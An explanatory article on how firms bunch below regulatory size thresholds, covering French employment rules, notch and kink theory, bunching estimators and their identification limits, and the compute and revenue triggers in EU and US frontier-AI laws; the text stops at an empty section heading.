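# Bunching at Regulatory Thresholds and What It Predicts for AI Compute and Revenue Triggers

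## How size thresholds work and which ones apply to AI developers

Suppose a French company with 49 employees has enough work for one more. Hiring that person would trigger duties that French law places on firms with 50 or more employees, including profit-sharing and wider consultation of staff. The new employee might add a few thousand euros a year to profit, but the duties could cost several times that. Some companies in this position hire anyway, while others stay at 49 and pay overtime or turn down the work. When enough companies stay at 49, French firms bunch at that size, and relatively few are just above it.

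Economists call such a pile bunching, meaning an unusual concentration of firms, people or products just on the favourable side of a threshold. A threshold is the value of a measured quantity, called the running variable, at which a rule starts or stops applying. Here the running variable is the number of employees and the threshold is 50. In other rules the running variable is a firm's revenue, the weight of a car or, in recent laws on AI, the amount of computation used to train a model. Bunching interests economists because they can use it to estimate roughly how much a rule costs. A company that turns away profitable work to stay at 49 employees presumably expects the duties to cost more than the work would earn.

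How strongly firms bunch depends on how the cost changes at the threshold. At a notch, the total cost or benefit jumps. Suppose each additional employee adds €8,000 a year to a company's profit as long as there are orders to fill, and the duties cost a flat €30,000 a year once the company has 50 employees. A company with enough orders for 50 people would gain €8,000 from the last hire but lose €30,000, so it earns €22,000 more by stopping at 49. With enough orders for 52, three extra hires would add €24,000, which is still €6,000 less than the duties cost. Growing past 49 raises profit only if the company has enough orders for at least 53 people, since four extra hires add €32,000.

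At a kink, the cost of the next unit changes but total cost does not jump. A kink would arise if the flat €30,000 were replaced with a levy of €3,000 a year on each employee beyond the forty-ninth. A company whose next hire would add €8,000 still hires, and keeps €5,000 after the levy. The levy stops only a company whose fiftieth employee would add less than €3,000. It also creates no range of sizes that a company would regret reaching, whereas the notch makes 50, 51 and 52 employees worse than 49.

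Many real rules combine a jump in total cost at the threshold with a higher cost for each unit above it. If a levy of €3,000 per employee applied to the whole workforce once a company reached fifty employees, the fiftieth hire would add €150,000 to the company's costs and each later hire would add €3,000.

### The compute and revenue triggers

Laws on advanced AI use two running variables. One is training compute, which lawmakers count in FLOP, single floating-point operations (an addition or multiplication of two numbers, for instance). The other is the developer's annual revenue. As of December 2026 these are the main triggers in force, enacted or proposed in the European Union and the United States:

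| Rule | Quantity measured | Line | Who it covers | What changes on crossing | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Cumulative training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | Providers of general-purpose models | Presumption of systemic risk: notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
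| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | Training compute | More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Providers | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | Duties apply from 2 August 2025 |
| EU guidelines, modified models | Compute spent on the modification | More than a third of the original model's training compute | Companies that modify another company's model | The modifier becomes a provider, with duties for the modification only | Duties apply from 2 August 2025 |
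| California SB 53 | Training compute, including later modifications | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers | A public report for each model, incident reports, whistleblower protection | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Gross revenue with affiliates, preceding calendar year | More than $500 million | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework, risk summaries, quarterly filings, civil penalties | 1 January 2026 |
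| New York RAISE Act | Training compute, as in California | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers | A public report for each model, incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Revenue, as in California | More than $500 million | Large frontier developers | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Training compute, as in California | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers | A public report for each model, incident reports, whistleblower protection | 1 January 2027 |
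| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Revenue, as in California | More than $500 million | Large frontier developers | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | Training compute, then developer size | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers | Published framework and incident reports; licensed outside verifiers for the largest | None; introduced 23 July 2026 |

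#### The European Union

The EU has the lower compute threshold. Its AI Act treats a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of distinct tasks, as carrying systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, an official text consolidated to 27 July 2026, the law presumes such capabilities once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is less rigid than France's fifty-employee threshold. Under Article 52, a provider whose model exceeds it may argue that the model does not present systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP avoids the presumption but may still have its model designated.

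A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, the classification rule has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission had little power to enforce it for the first year. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers on 2 August 2026.

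The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, without reopening the AI Act itself. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged an update. The July text still has the original number.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold has a weaker legal status because it comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind courts. Under the guidelines, compute above that threshold, together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, is an indication that a model is general-purpose. The provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy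 and publish a summary of the training data.

Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Its duties cover only what it changed. The rule applies only to these downstream companies. Orrick's law firm summary, *EU Commission* (2025), explains that a developer's further training of its own model counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The modifier's threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that took 6 × 10^25 to train, and 10^25 for a model trained with half as much compute. Because the threshold varies with the original model, modifiers have no single number to stay under. The law firm Freshfields describes one exception, for modifiers that neither know nor can estimate the original figure. Their threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (roughly 3.3 × 10^24)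 if the original carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (roughly 3.3 × 10^22) if it is an ordinary general-purpose model. These fixed thresholds could apply often, since developers of leading models tend not to disclose their training compute.

#### California, New York and Illinois

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states that have enacted laws on frontier models. California was first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois then adopted nearly the same definitions, so California's wording largely determines the US thresholds.

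The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a frontier model as a foundation model (broadly, what the EU calls general-purpose) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model, or who has started to train one and intends to use that much compute. A developer can therefore come under the law as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26. Because the definition includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, a developer does not seem able to leave the law's scope by making its next model smaller. California has no counterpart to the EU's one-third rule, but a company that lightly fine-tunes another's frontier model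 appears to stay outside the law, because the definition depends on the compute that the company itself has used or intends to use.

The revenue trigger applies only to developers that already meet the compute trigger. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. Revenue from any business counts, not only revenue from AI. A small laboratory that belongs to a retailer with billions in sales would therefore qualify with its first frontier model, while an independent laboratory with $499 million in sales would not.

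GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full act, including the duties of developers above and below the revenue threshold. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new or substantially modified frontier model that includes the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers, or mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the act defines by a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

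A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must add summaries of its risk assessments to each model's report, send the state a summary of risks from its internal use of models every three months, and give staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns. The penalty clause, which allows up to $1 million per violation, applies only to these large frontier developers. Smaller developers above 10^26 operations also have duties under SB 53, but the act provides little means of enforcing them apart from whistleblower lawsuits.

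New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, originally set its thresholds by compute spending. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the first version covered developers that had spent more than $5 million in compute on a single model and more than $100 million in total. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces both figures with California's two thresholds. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that the change is final and takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York allows 72 hours for incident reports, instead of California's 15 days. A large frontier developer must also have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership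 or other reported facts change. Large developers together pay the costs of the office that runs the scheme. The penalty clause also names only large developers, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois has the most extensive requirements, under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly disclosure statement and a fee from 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must also have a published framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty begins.

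#### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four colleagues, introduced a bill in Congress on 23 July 2026, H.R. 9925, that uses the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes requirements that would rise with the size of the developer and thresholds that the Department of Commerce could adjust by rule. Large developers would publish a framework and report incidents, and the very largest would hire licensed outside organisations to verify their practices.

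### Which costs come once and which recur

A duty with a one-time fixed cost affects a company differently from one whose cost recurs every year or grows with sales, and these laws include all three kinds.

Writing the first framework is the clearest one-off cost. California requires it to address ten topics, from cybersecurity for model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) to the use of outside assessors, whether a company has $501 million in revenue or $50 billion. Setting up the staff channel and preparing a first disclosure statement are also one-off costs. Some developers have already spent much of this money. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were publishing such frameworks voluntarily.

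Other costs recur. A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and file its internal-use summaries every quarter in all three states, though it may arrange a different schedule for the summaries. The annual Illinois audit is probably the most expensive of these requirements, since the developer pays for it and the auditor must see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents.

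Some compliance costs depend on how many models a developer releases. Each new or substantially modified frontier model needs its own report in the three states, and each model with systemic risk needs its own evaluation in the EU. A developer that releases six such models a year does this work six times, regardless of its revenue. The state reports may add little cost, because the states accept a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a model, if it contains the required information.

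Very little of what these rules cost a developer grows with revenue. New York divides its office's running costs among large developers "in pro rata shares", but the act does not specify in proportion to what. If the shares are equal, each developer pays a flat fee that falls as more companies qualify. If they are based on revenue, the charge is a small tax on sales. The EU's maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, so it stays flat up to a turnover of €500 million and then rises by three cents with each further euro. This creates a kink in the penalty a provider risks, but not in its cost of complying.

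Nearly everything else in the table is a notch. No law adds duties for each FLOP beyond 10^25 or 10^26, and none of the American duties becomes heavier between $501 million and $50 billion in revenue. But the size of the notch at 10^26 depends on the developer's revenue. A start-up with $80 million in revenue that trains its first frontier model takes on per-model reports and incident reporting. A company with $2 billion in revenue takes on those duties plus the framework, the quarterly filings, the disclosure statements, the Illinois audit and the exposure to penalties, all from the same training run. The start-up takes on the rest only in the calendar year after its revenue passes $500 million.

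## Theory: which firms stop at a threshold

In the example of the 49-employee French company, every extra hire added the same €8,000. But most companies gain less from each hire than from the one before, so they lose little by forgoing the last few. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, build this into a model of French firms facing the fifty-employee rules. They start from a 1978 model by the economist Robert Lucas, in which firms differ only in their managers' ability, and add a rule that applies above a certain size.

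### The firm's choice

A firm with n employees produces αn^θ and pays each employee a wage w, so it earns

αn^θ − wn

Here α is the manager's ability. Returns to hiring diminish because the manager has limited time and attention, and the exponent θ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how quickly. At θ = 0.5, a firm must quadruple its staff to double its output. Without any rule, the firm hires until one more employee would add output worth no more than the wage, and firms with more able managers end up larger.

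The rule applies to firms with more than N employees. They pay a fixed cost F, and τ multiplies their labour cost (τ = 1.01 means a 1% increase), so they earn

αn^θ − τwn − F

The multiplier covers the whole workforce and not only the employees beyond N.

What a firm does depends on the size it would choose if the rule did not exist:

- A firm that would have N employees or fewer carries on as before.
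- A firm that would be somewhat larger than N stops at exactly N.
- A firm that would be much larger grows past N and pays. If τ is above 1, it also hires fewer people than it otherwise would.

As in the earlier example, nobody chooses a size just above N. The marginal buncher is the firm on the border between stopping and growing. If its manager has ability α_r, and it would choose n_r employees once it paid, then

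α_r N^θ − wN = α_r n_r^θ − τwn_r − F

The left side is the marginal buncher's profit at the threshold, and the right side is the most it can earn above the threshold. Firms with abler managers than the marginal buncher's grow past the threshold. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, derive the same kind of condition for people whose income tax jumps at a certain income. In both settings, of all the firms or people that stop at the threshold because of the rule, the marginal buncher would otherwise have been the furthest above it.

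### A case with a simple solution

With θ = 0.5 the condition becomes short enough to solve by hand. Let r be the size a firm would choose without the rule, divided by N, so that a firm with r = 1.2 would be 20% larger than the threshold. A firm that would choose rN employees must have α = 2w√(rN). If it stops at N, it earns wN(2√r − 1). If it grows, it chooses rN/τ² employees and earns wNr/τ − F. Setting the two profits equal and dividing by wN gives

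r/τ − 2√r + 1 = F/(wN)

The right side is the fixed cost as a share of the wage bill at the threshold. The equation has two solutions, and the one above 1 applies to the marginal buncher.

Garicano and colleagues illustrate their model with N = 49, τ = 1.01 and a fixed cost of 7% of one employee's yearly wage. The equation then gives r of about 1.25. The marginal buncher would have 61 employees without the rule and 60 if it paid the rule's costs, so no firm has more than 49 but fewer than about 60 employees, which matches the paper. The table gives the profit that firms of different sizes lose under each option, in units of one employee's yearly wage.

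| Employees without the rule | Lost by stopping at 49 | Lost by growing past 49 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | None | Not relevant | Stays at 45 |
| 52 | 0.04 | 0.58 | Stops at 49 |
| 55 | 0.17 | 0.61 | Stops at 49 |
| 61.2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | Indifferent between 49 and 60 |
| 70 | 1.87 | 0.76 | Grows to 68.6 |
| 80 | 3.78 | 0.86 | Grows to 78.4 |

In this illustration, crossing the threshold costs a firm a little over half of one employee's yearly wage, yet it deters firms that would otherwise hire up to twelve more people. Stopping short costs them little because profit hardly changes near a firm's most profitable size. A firm that would otherwise have 55 employees loses only 0.17 of a yearly wage by stopping at 49, because the other six would have produced barely more than their wages.

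If the rule imposes only a fixed cost, τ equals 1 and the condition simplifies to

r = (1 + √(F/(wN)))²

Even a small fixed cost at a threshold can produce noticeable bunching. A cost of 1% of the wage bill leads firms that would have been up to 21% larger to stop there. Quadrupling the cost to 4% only about doubles that range, to 44%.

These figures depend heavily on θ. In their online appendix, Garicano and colleagues give the condition for any value of it:

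F/w = N − (τ/θ)n_r[(N/n_r)^θ − 1 + θ]

A fixed cost of 1% of the wage bill stops firms that would otherwise have been up to 21% larger when θ is 0.5, and up to 35% larger when θ is 0.8, the preferred value for the estimates. θ also affects the cost an economist would infer from observed bunching. If the firms that stop at the threshold would otherwise have been up to 21% larger, the fixed cost is 1% of the wage bill when θ is 0.5 but about 0.4% when θ is 0.8.

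### Fixed and variable compliance costs

A fixed cost affects whether a firm crosses the threshold, but not how large it becomes afterwards. Once the firm pays F, the next employee costs the same as before, so it hires as many people as it would have without the rule. The size distribution therefore has a spike at N and a gap just above it, then returns to its usual level.

A variable cost also produces the spike and the gap, but it makes every firm above the threshold smaller as well. With θ = 0.5 and τ = 1.01, each of them employs about 2% fewer people. Firm sizes roughly follow a power law, so a plot of the number of firms against size is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. When all the large firms shrink by the same percentage, the number of firms at every size above the gap falls by the same proportion, which shifts the line down without changing its slope. Garicano and colleagues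 treat this shift as strong evidence of a variable cost, since a fixed cost alone would not produce it.

The shift can be hard to see. In their illustration, the number of firms at each size above 60 falls by only about 0.6%, whereas the spike at 49 holds about 2% of all firms, roughly ten times as many as the power law predicts. The spike and the gap are easier to see, but they are weak evidence of which kind of cost caused them. A fixed cost of 0.56 of a yearly wage, with no variable cost, would also leave a gap from 49 to 60. Similarly, Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation*, simulate a yearly fixed cost and a payroll tax separately and find nearly the same distribution between 40 and 59 employees. They doubt that anyone could tell the two apart without data on productivity or profits.

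A fixed compliance cost can also create a notch where the law has only a kink. *Thresholds, Informality, and Partitions of Compliance* (Kanbur and Keen, 2014) gives the example of a tax that applies only to income above a threshold. The tax bill rises smoothly from zero, but anyone who owes any tax must keep records and file a return, so the total cost jumps at the threshold.

These calculations hold the wage constant. In the full model, firms that stop or shrink need fewer workers, which pushes wages down. Firms below the threshold then grow a little and more people start small firms, so the rule slightly changes the distribution even far from N. Under a purely fixed cost, the lower wage also makes the firms beyond the gap slightly larger.

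### Frictions

The model predicts a spike at exactly N and an empty gap above it. Data rarely show so clean a pattern, partly because firms differ in more than α. Kleven and Waseem show that when some taxpayers respond more strongly than others, the gap fills gradually from its far end. Only the part nearest the threshold stays empty, because nobody gains by being there, whatever their preferences. For example, suppose a tax on all income rises from 10% to 12% once someone earns more than €100,000. Anyone earning between €100,000 and about €102,270 then takes home less than someone earning exactly €100,000.

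Because of frictions, some people and firms remain even in the range just above the threshold. Kleven and Waseem assume that some taxpayers do not react to the threshold, perhaps because they do not know about it or because changing their income is too much trouble. The rest can choose their income precisely. If a quarter do not react, the spike loses a quarter of its height but stays sharp, and the range just above the threshold keeps a quarter of its usual density.

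*Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) makes the opposite assumption, that everybody reacts, but each person or firm can choose only from a few scattered options. A builder who works on €40,000 contracts cannot aim for sales of exactly €499,000. Those with an option just below a notch take it, and those whose nearest option is just above often accept a lower one to avoid the cost of crossing. This produces a pile that spreads out below the threshold, a sudden drop at the threshold, and a thinned but not empty range above. At a kink, the same friction spreads the pile almost evenly over both sides. The shape of the pile is therefore some guide to the friction behind it. A sharp spike fits Kleven and Waseem's account, while a broad pile below the threshold fits that of Anagol and colleagues.

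Errors in the data also make a threshold's effect harder to see. French laws count employees in slightly different ways, so a firm with 49 employees under one law may have 51 in its tax return. Garicano and colleagues add random errors to their illustration. When the errors have a standard deviation of roughly 15%, the spike becomes a rounded bulge and the gap a shallow valley. At roughly 50%, the rule's effect is almost invisible, although firms in the model respond just as strongly.

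### Other ways to stay below

Besides producing less, a firm can stay below a 50-employee threshold by having its 49 employees work longer hours or by buying machines instead of hiring a fiftieth. Garicano and colleagues find some signs of both in France. These substitutes reduce the profit a firm loses by stopping at the threshold, so for any given compliance cost, more firms stop and the gap above the threshold widens. An economist who ignores them will overestimate the compliance cost. In line with this, Garicano and colleagues' estimate of τ falls as they allow firms to replace labour with capital more easily.

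When a company with 60 employees splits into two subsidiaries of 30, there is one fewer firm above 50, but the spike at 49 does not grow. The owner has to keep separate accounts, show that the subsidiaries run independently and accept less control over them. Many laws also limit this option by counting related companies together, as California's does with affiliates' revenue.

Some firms may close or leave the market that the rule covers. Kleven and Waseem point out that this is unlikely just above a notch, where a firm loses almost nothing by moving down to the threshold. Leaving is more attractive further up, where a firm would lose much more by moving down. If many firms leave, there will be fewer firms even beyond the gap, which could look like the downward shift that a variable cost causes.

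Firms can also stay below a tax threshold by hiding their true size, which Kanbur and Keen distinguish from really shrinking. Suppose a firm with sales above €100,000 must pay a 15% tax on all its sales plus €10,000 in compliance costs, while hiding costs it 20% of its sales. If we ignore all other costs, a firm that could sell €120,000 does best to shrink, since it keeps €100,000 that way and only €96,000 by hiding. Hiding is best for firms that could sell between €125,000 and €200,000, and paying the tax is best above that.

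If all the firms that hide sales declare just under €100,000, the spike in declared sales includes firms with true potential of up to €200,000. Only those with potential below €125,000 have given up any business. Taken at face value, the declared figures would suggest that the rule held back firms up to twice the size of the threshold, when the real limit is 25% above it. True sales would show a much narrower gap. Firms that declare only part of their sales make the declared figures harder still to interpret, because the amount they declare may fall inside the gap, where no honest firm would choose to be. Kanbur and Keen note that this would make them obvious targets for an audit.

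Misreporting seems to contribute to the bunching in France. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) finds the spike at 49 employees in the sizes that firms declare for tax but not in sizes rebuilt from social security records.

### Growth over time

The basic model has a single period, so a one-off cost and a yearly cost have the same effect in it. Gourio and Roys model firms that grow and shrink at random and pay a one-off cost the first time they cross the threshold. A firm that waits another year saves a year's interest on that cost, and it may close before it has to pay. If interest is 5% and the yearly chance of closing is also 5%, a one-off cost affects the decision about as much as a yearly cost one-tenth the size.

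Firms wait much longer to cross a threshold when the compliance cost recurs every year than when they pay it once. Suppose the cost is 4.9 yearly wages and the threshold is 49 employees, with θ = 0.5. A firm that pays every year stays at 49 until it would otherwise have about 85 employees. A firm that pays once, and is certain to grow, crosses when it would otherwise have about 59. Uncertainty lengthens the wait. In Gourio and Roys's model, firms with more volatile business wait longer even if the compliance cost is the same, because a firm that crosses and then loses business has paid a cost it could have avoided.

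A one-off cost also fills the gap above the threshold, because firms that have already paid it can ignore the threshold and may settle at 50 or 52 employees if their business declines. The spike at 49 remains because firms that have never crossed still wait there. Looking only at firms that have crossed before should therefore help show whether the cost is one-off, since a one-off cost predicts no bunching among them. The French evidence is disputed. Gourio and Roys find much weaker bunching among these firms, while Garicano and colleagues find that they still tend to stall at 49 and doubt that the cost is simply one-off.

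Garicano and colleagues also extend their model to include gradual hiring, by assuming that a large change in headcount costs disproportionately more than a small one. A firm with 49 employees that now wants 65 may then spend a year or two at 55, even though 55 is a bad size to stay at. Such firms partly fill the gap above the threshold, and they fill more of it when rapid hiring is more expensive.

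How long a firm waits at the threshold depends on how fast it grows. With a yearly cost and r = 1.25, a firm whose unrestricted size grows by 5% a year stops for about four and a half years. A firm that doubles every year stops for less than four months, so annual records might never show it there.

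## The estimators: measuring excess mass and what it can identify

Nobody can observe the size a firm would have chosen without a rule, so economists measuring bunching have to estimate the counterfactual distribution from data that the threshold has already changed. They usually fit a curve to the data well away from the threshold and extend it across the part nearby.

Emmanuel Saez introduced the approach in 2010 with a study of kinks in the US income tax. He measured the height of the distribution on either side of the bunching and, in effect, drew a straight line between the two. A year later, using Danish tax records, Chetty, Friedman, Olsen and Pistaferri replaced the line with a polynomial fitted to a much wider range of data. Kleven and Waseem extended the method to notches in 2013. By the time Kleven reviewed the method in *Bunching* (2016), economists were also applying it to social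 insurance, education and regulation.

### A worked example

Suppose a country taxes income at 10% and charges everyone who earns more than €100,000 an extra €1,800 a year. Someone who earns exactly €100,000 keeps €90,000, and so does someone who earns €102,000. Anyone in between would take home more by earning only €100,000. The table gives invented counts of taxpayers near this notch, in thousands.

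| Income (€ thousand) | Actual count | Fitted count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–92 | 203 | 200 | +3 |
| 92–94 | 186 | 190 | −4 |
| 94–96 | 179 | 180 | −1 |
| 96–98 | 172 | 170 | +2 |
| 98–100 | 280 | 160 | +120 |
| 100–102 | 90 | 150 | −60 |
| 102–104 | 100 | 140 | −40 |
| 104–106 | 110 | 130 | −20 |
| 106–108 | 118 | 120 | −2 |
| 108–110 | 111 | 110 | +1 |
| 110–112 | 104 | 100 | +4 |
| 112–114 | 87 | 90 | −3 |

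The economist first sorts taxpayers into bins, here €2,000 wide. One bin has to end exactly at the threshold, because a bin that straddled it would combine the excess of taxpayers on one side with the gap on the other.

The next step is to choose a window of bins that the threshold has affected and leave them out of the fit. The lower end is usually easy to see, and in this example the count leaps at €98,000. The upper end is harder to see because the shortfall above a notch fades gradually. Kleven and Waseem's solution, which also appears as a chapter of Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, relies on the fact that everyone in the pile came from above the threshold. The excess mass should therefore equal the missing mass. They fit

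c_j = β₀ + β₁z_j + β₂z_j² + … + β_p z_j^p + (a separate term for each bin in the window) + error

where c_j is the number of people in bin j and z_j is the income at that bin. The separate terms stop the bins in the window from influencing the curve. Kleven and Waseem use a fifth-degree polynomial for self-employed people, but a straight line is enough for this example.

When the window ends at €102,000, the line gives an excess of 126,000 people below the threshold and only 54,000 missing above it. The economist then moves the upper end to €104,000 and refits the line, which gives an excess of 122,000 and 96,000 missing. At €106,000 both figures are 120,000, so the economist stops there. The table shows this last fit.

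To express the excess in euros, the economist divides it by the height of the fitted line. Just above the threshold, the line has 75,000 people per €1,000 of income, so the excess of 120,000 people corresponds to €1,600. If everyone responded in the same way and without friction, the marginal buncher would have earned €101,600 without the notch. But everyone who would have earned up to €102,000 gains by moving down, so some people must not be responding.

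The standard error comes from a bootstrap. The economist randomly resamples the differences between actual and fitted counts outside the window, adds them to the fitted counts and estimates the excess again. The standard error is the standard deviation of these estimates over many repetitions. In this example it is about 3,000 people if the window stays fixed. It is small because the points outside the window lie close to the line. But it would be just as small if the true counterfactual distribution had a hump inside the window, where there is nothing to check the line against.

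### Measuring frictions in Pakistan

In the example, 90,000 people remain between €100,000 and €102,000, compared with the 150,000 the line predicts. Kleven and Waseem use this share, 60%, as their measure of friction. If only 40% of people respond, the pile would hold 120,000 / 0.4 = 300,000 people without friction, and the marginal buncher would come from about €104,000.

They treat this as a lower bound because people further above the threshold gain less by moving, so smaller obstacles can stop them and the share who stay is probably higher. For an upper bound, they use the point where the actual and fitted counts meet, which is €106,000 in the example. The marginal buncher would come from there if everyone were equally responsive and friction explained all the people left in between.

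They used about 4 million Pakistani tax returns for 2006 to 2009. Pakistan taxed a person's whole income at a single rate that rose with each bracket, so every bracket began with a notch. At 500,000 rupees, one more rupee of income raised a self-employed person's tax by 12,500 rupees and an employee's by 5,000.

Kleven and Waseem found sharp bunching below every notch they studied, but also many people just above it, where earning less would have left them better off. Depending on the notch, between 51% and 86% of the self-employed people in that range stayed there. Among employees the share was as high as 90%. Without friction, bunching would have been two to seven times larger for the self-employed and up to ten times larger for employees.

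Some of the people who stayed in the range probably misunderstood the tax schedule. Around 15% to 30% of them miscalculated the tax due on the income they reported, compared with 5% to 10% of people who bunched. Almost everyone who started in the range had left it after three years, although newcomers partly replaced them.

Even after this correction, people did not seem very sensitive to tax rates. Economists measure that sensitivity with an elasticity, here the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra rupee they earn. The lower bounds for the self-employed were mostly between 0.05 and 0.15, and the estimates for employees were generally around 0.05 or less. People moved a long way because the notches were very costly to cross, so a large pile at a notch is not in itself evidence of a high elasticity.

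### Can bunching identify an elasticity?

A kink gives an economist less to work with because it leaves no gap. People who would have earned slightly more than the threshold stop at it, and people who would have earned much more also cut back, so the distribution above the threshold shifts down and fills the space that the bunchers left. The size of the pile is

excess mass = ∫ h₀(z) dz, from z* to z* + Δz

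where z* is the threshold, h₀ is the counterfactual distribution and Δz is how far above the threshold the marginal buncher would have been. The economist can estimate the left side but knows neither Δz nor the height of h₀ over that stretch.

Suppose 30,000 people bunch at a kink at €50,000, above which people keep 10% less of each extra euro. If the counterfactual distribution had 10,000 people for every €1,000 just above the threshold, the marginal buncher gave up €3,000, or 6% of €50,000, so the elasticity is 0.6. The same histogram could also come from a counterfactual with 20,000 people for every €1,000, which would make the elasticity 0.3, or with 5,000, which would make it 1.2.

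Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020) prove this in general in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*. For any positive elasticity, they can construct a smooth distribution of preferences that reproduces the observed incomes exactly, including the pile, so more data from the same tax schedule would not identify the elasticity. In their view, Saez's straight line and Chetty and colleagues' polynomial are assumptions that stand in for the missing information.

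Blomquist and colleagues argue that the usual defence of this assumption is circular. The defence is that the assumption does little harm at a small kink, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. But the length of the stretch depends on the elasticity, so nobody can tell whether it is short without already knowing the elasticity they are trying to estimate.

Using nearly the same data as Saez, on married US taxpayers in the 1960s, they tested how much the assumption matters. At the kink, the tax rate on extra income rose from zero to an average of 16%. Their bounds require only that the density of preferences inside the window stays between its values at the two edges, as it would if it rose or fell steadily.

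| Window around the kink | Saez's method | Chetty and colleagues' method | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±$1,000 | 0.088 | 0.156 | 0.036 to 0.144 |
| ±$2,000 | 0.157 | 0.247 | 0 to 0.385 |
| ±$3,000 | 0.335 | 0.378 | 0 to 0.908 |
| ±$4,000 | 0.390 | 0.454 | 0 to 1.516 |

Both standard estimates at least double as the window widens, although the taxpayers and the tax are the same. With a window of ±$2,000 or more, the bounds include zero. The number of taxpayers at each income level rises steeply across this kink, and a steep enough rise could account for everyone inside the window without any response to the tax.

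In theory, notches are more informative than kinks. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2022) shows that a notch can identify the elasticity through the empty interval above it, whatever the distribution of preferences. The upper end of that interval is where the marginal buncher would settle if they crossed the notch. Because the economist knows the tax schedule, they can solve for the elasticity that makes the marginal buncher indifferent between the two ends.

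Blomquist and colleagues accept the result but doubt its practical value, because it depends on a particular form of preferences in which everyone has the same elasticity, and because real data seldom contain an empty interval. The Pakistani data support the second objection, since even the range just above each notch was far from empty. Kleven and Waseem's correction for friction avoids this problem only by assuming that the share of unresponsive people is the same farther above the notch.

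For kinks, Bertanha and colleagues propose bounding the elasticity by assuming a limit on how steeply the unseen part of the distribution can rise or fall. They applied this to the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US payment to low-income workers whose phase-in and phase-out create kinks. For married self-employed people, Saez's method gives an elasticity of 0.77. Their lower bound is 0.48, and a statistical model that also uses taxpayers' characteristics gives 0.55. Under the formula they cite, the best top tax rate is 37% for an elasticity of 0.77 and 48% for 0.48. For unmarried self-employed people, the estimates varied much less across methods. They recommend routinely running several methods, which seems sensible, though agreement between methods could still reflect a shared mistake.

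### Better counterfactuals

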